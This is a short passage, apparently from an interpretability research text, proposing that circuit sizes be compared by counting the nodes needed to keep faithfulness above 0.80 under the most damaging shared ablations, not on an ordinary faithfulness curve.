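All of these tests except the comparison with a replacement model work for neurons as well as features, so they could be used to compare circuit sizes. Researchers could count the nodes needed to keep faithfulness above 0.80 under the most damaging shared choice of ablations, rather than the nodes needed to reach 0.80 on an ordinary faithfulness curve. Two circuits that tie on that curve at 200 nodes might need very different numbers of nodes to pass the stricter test.
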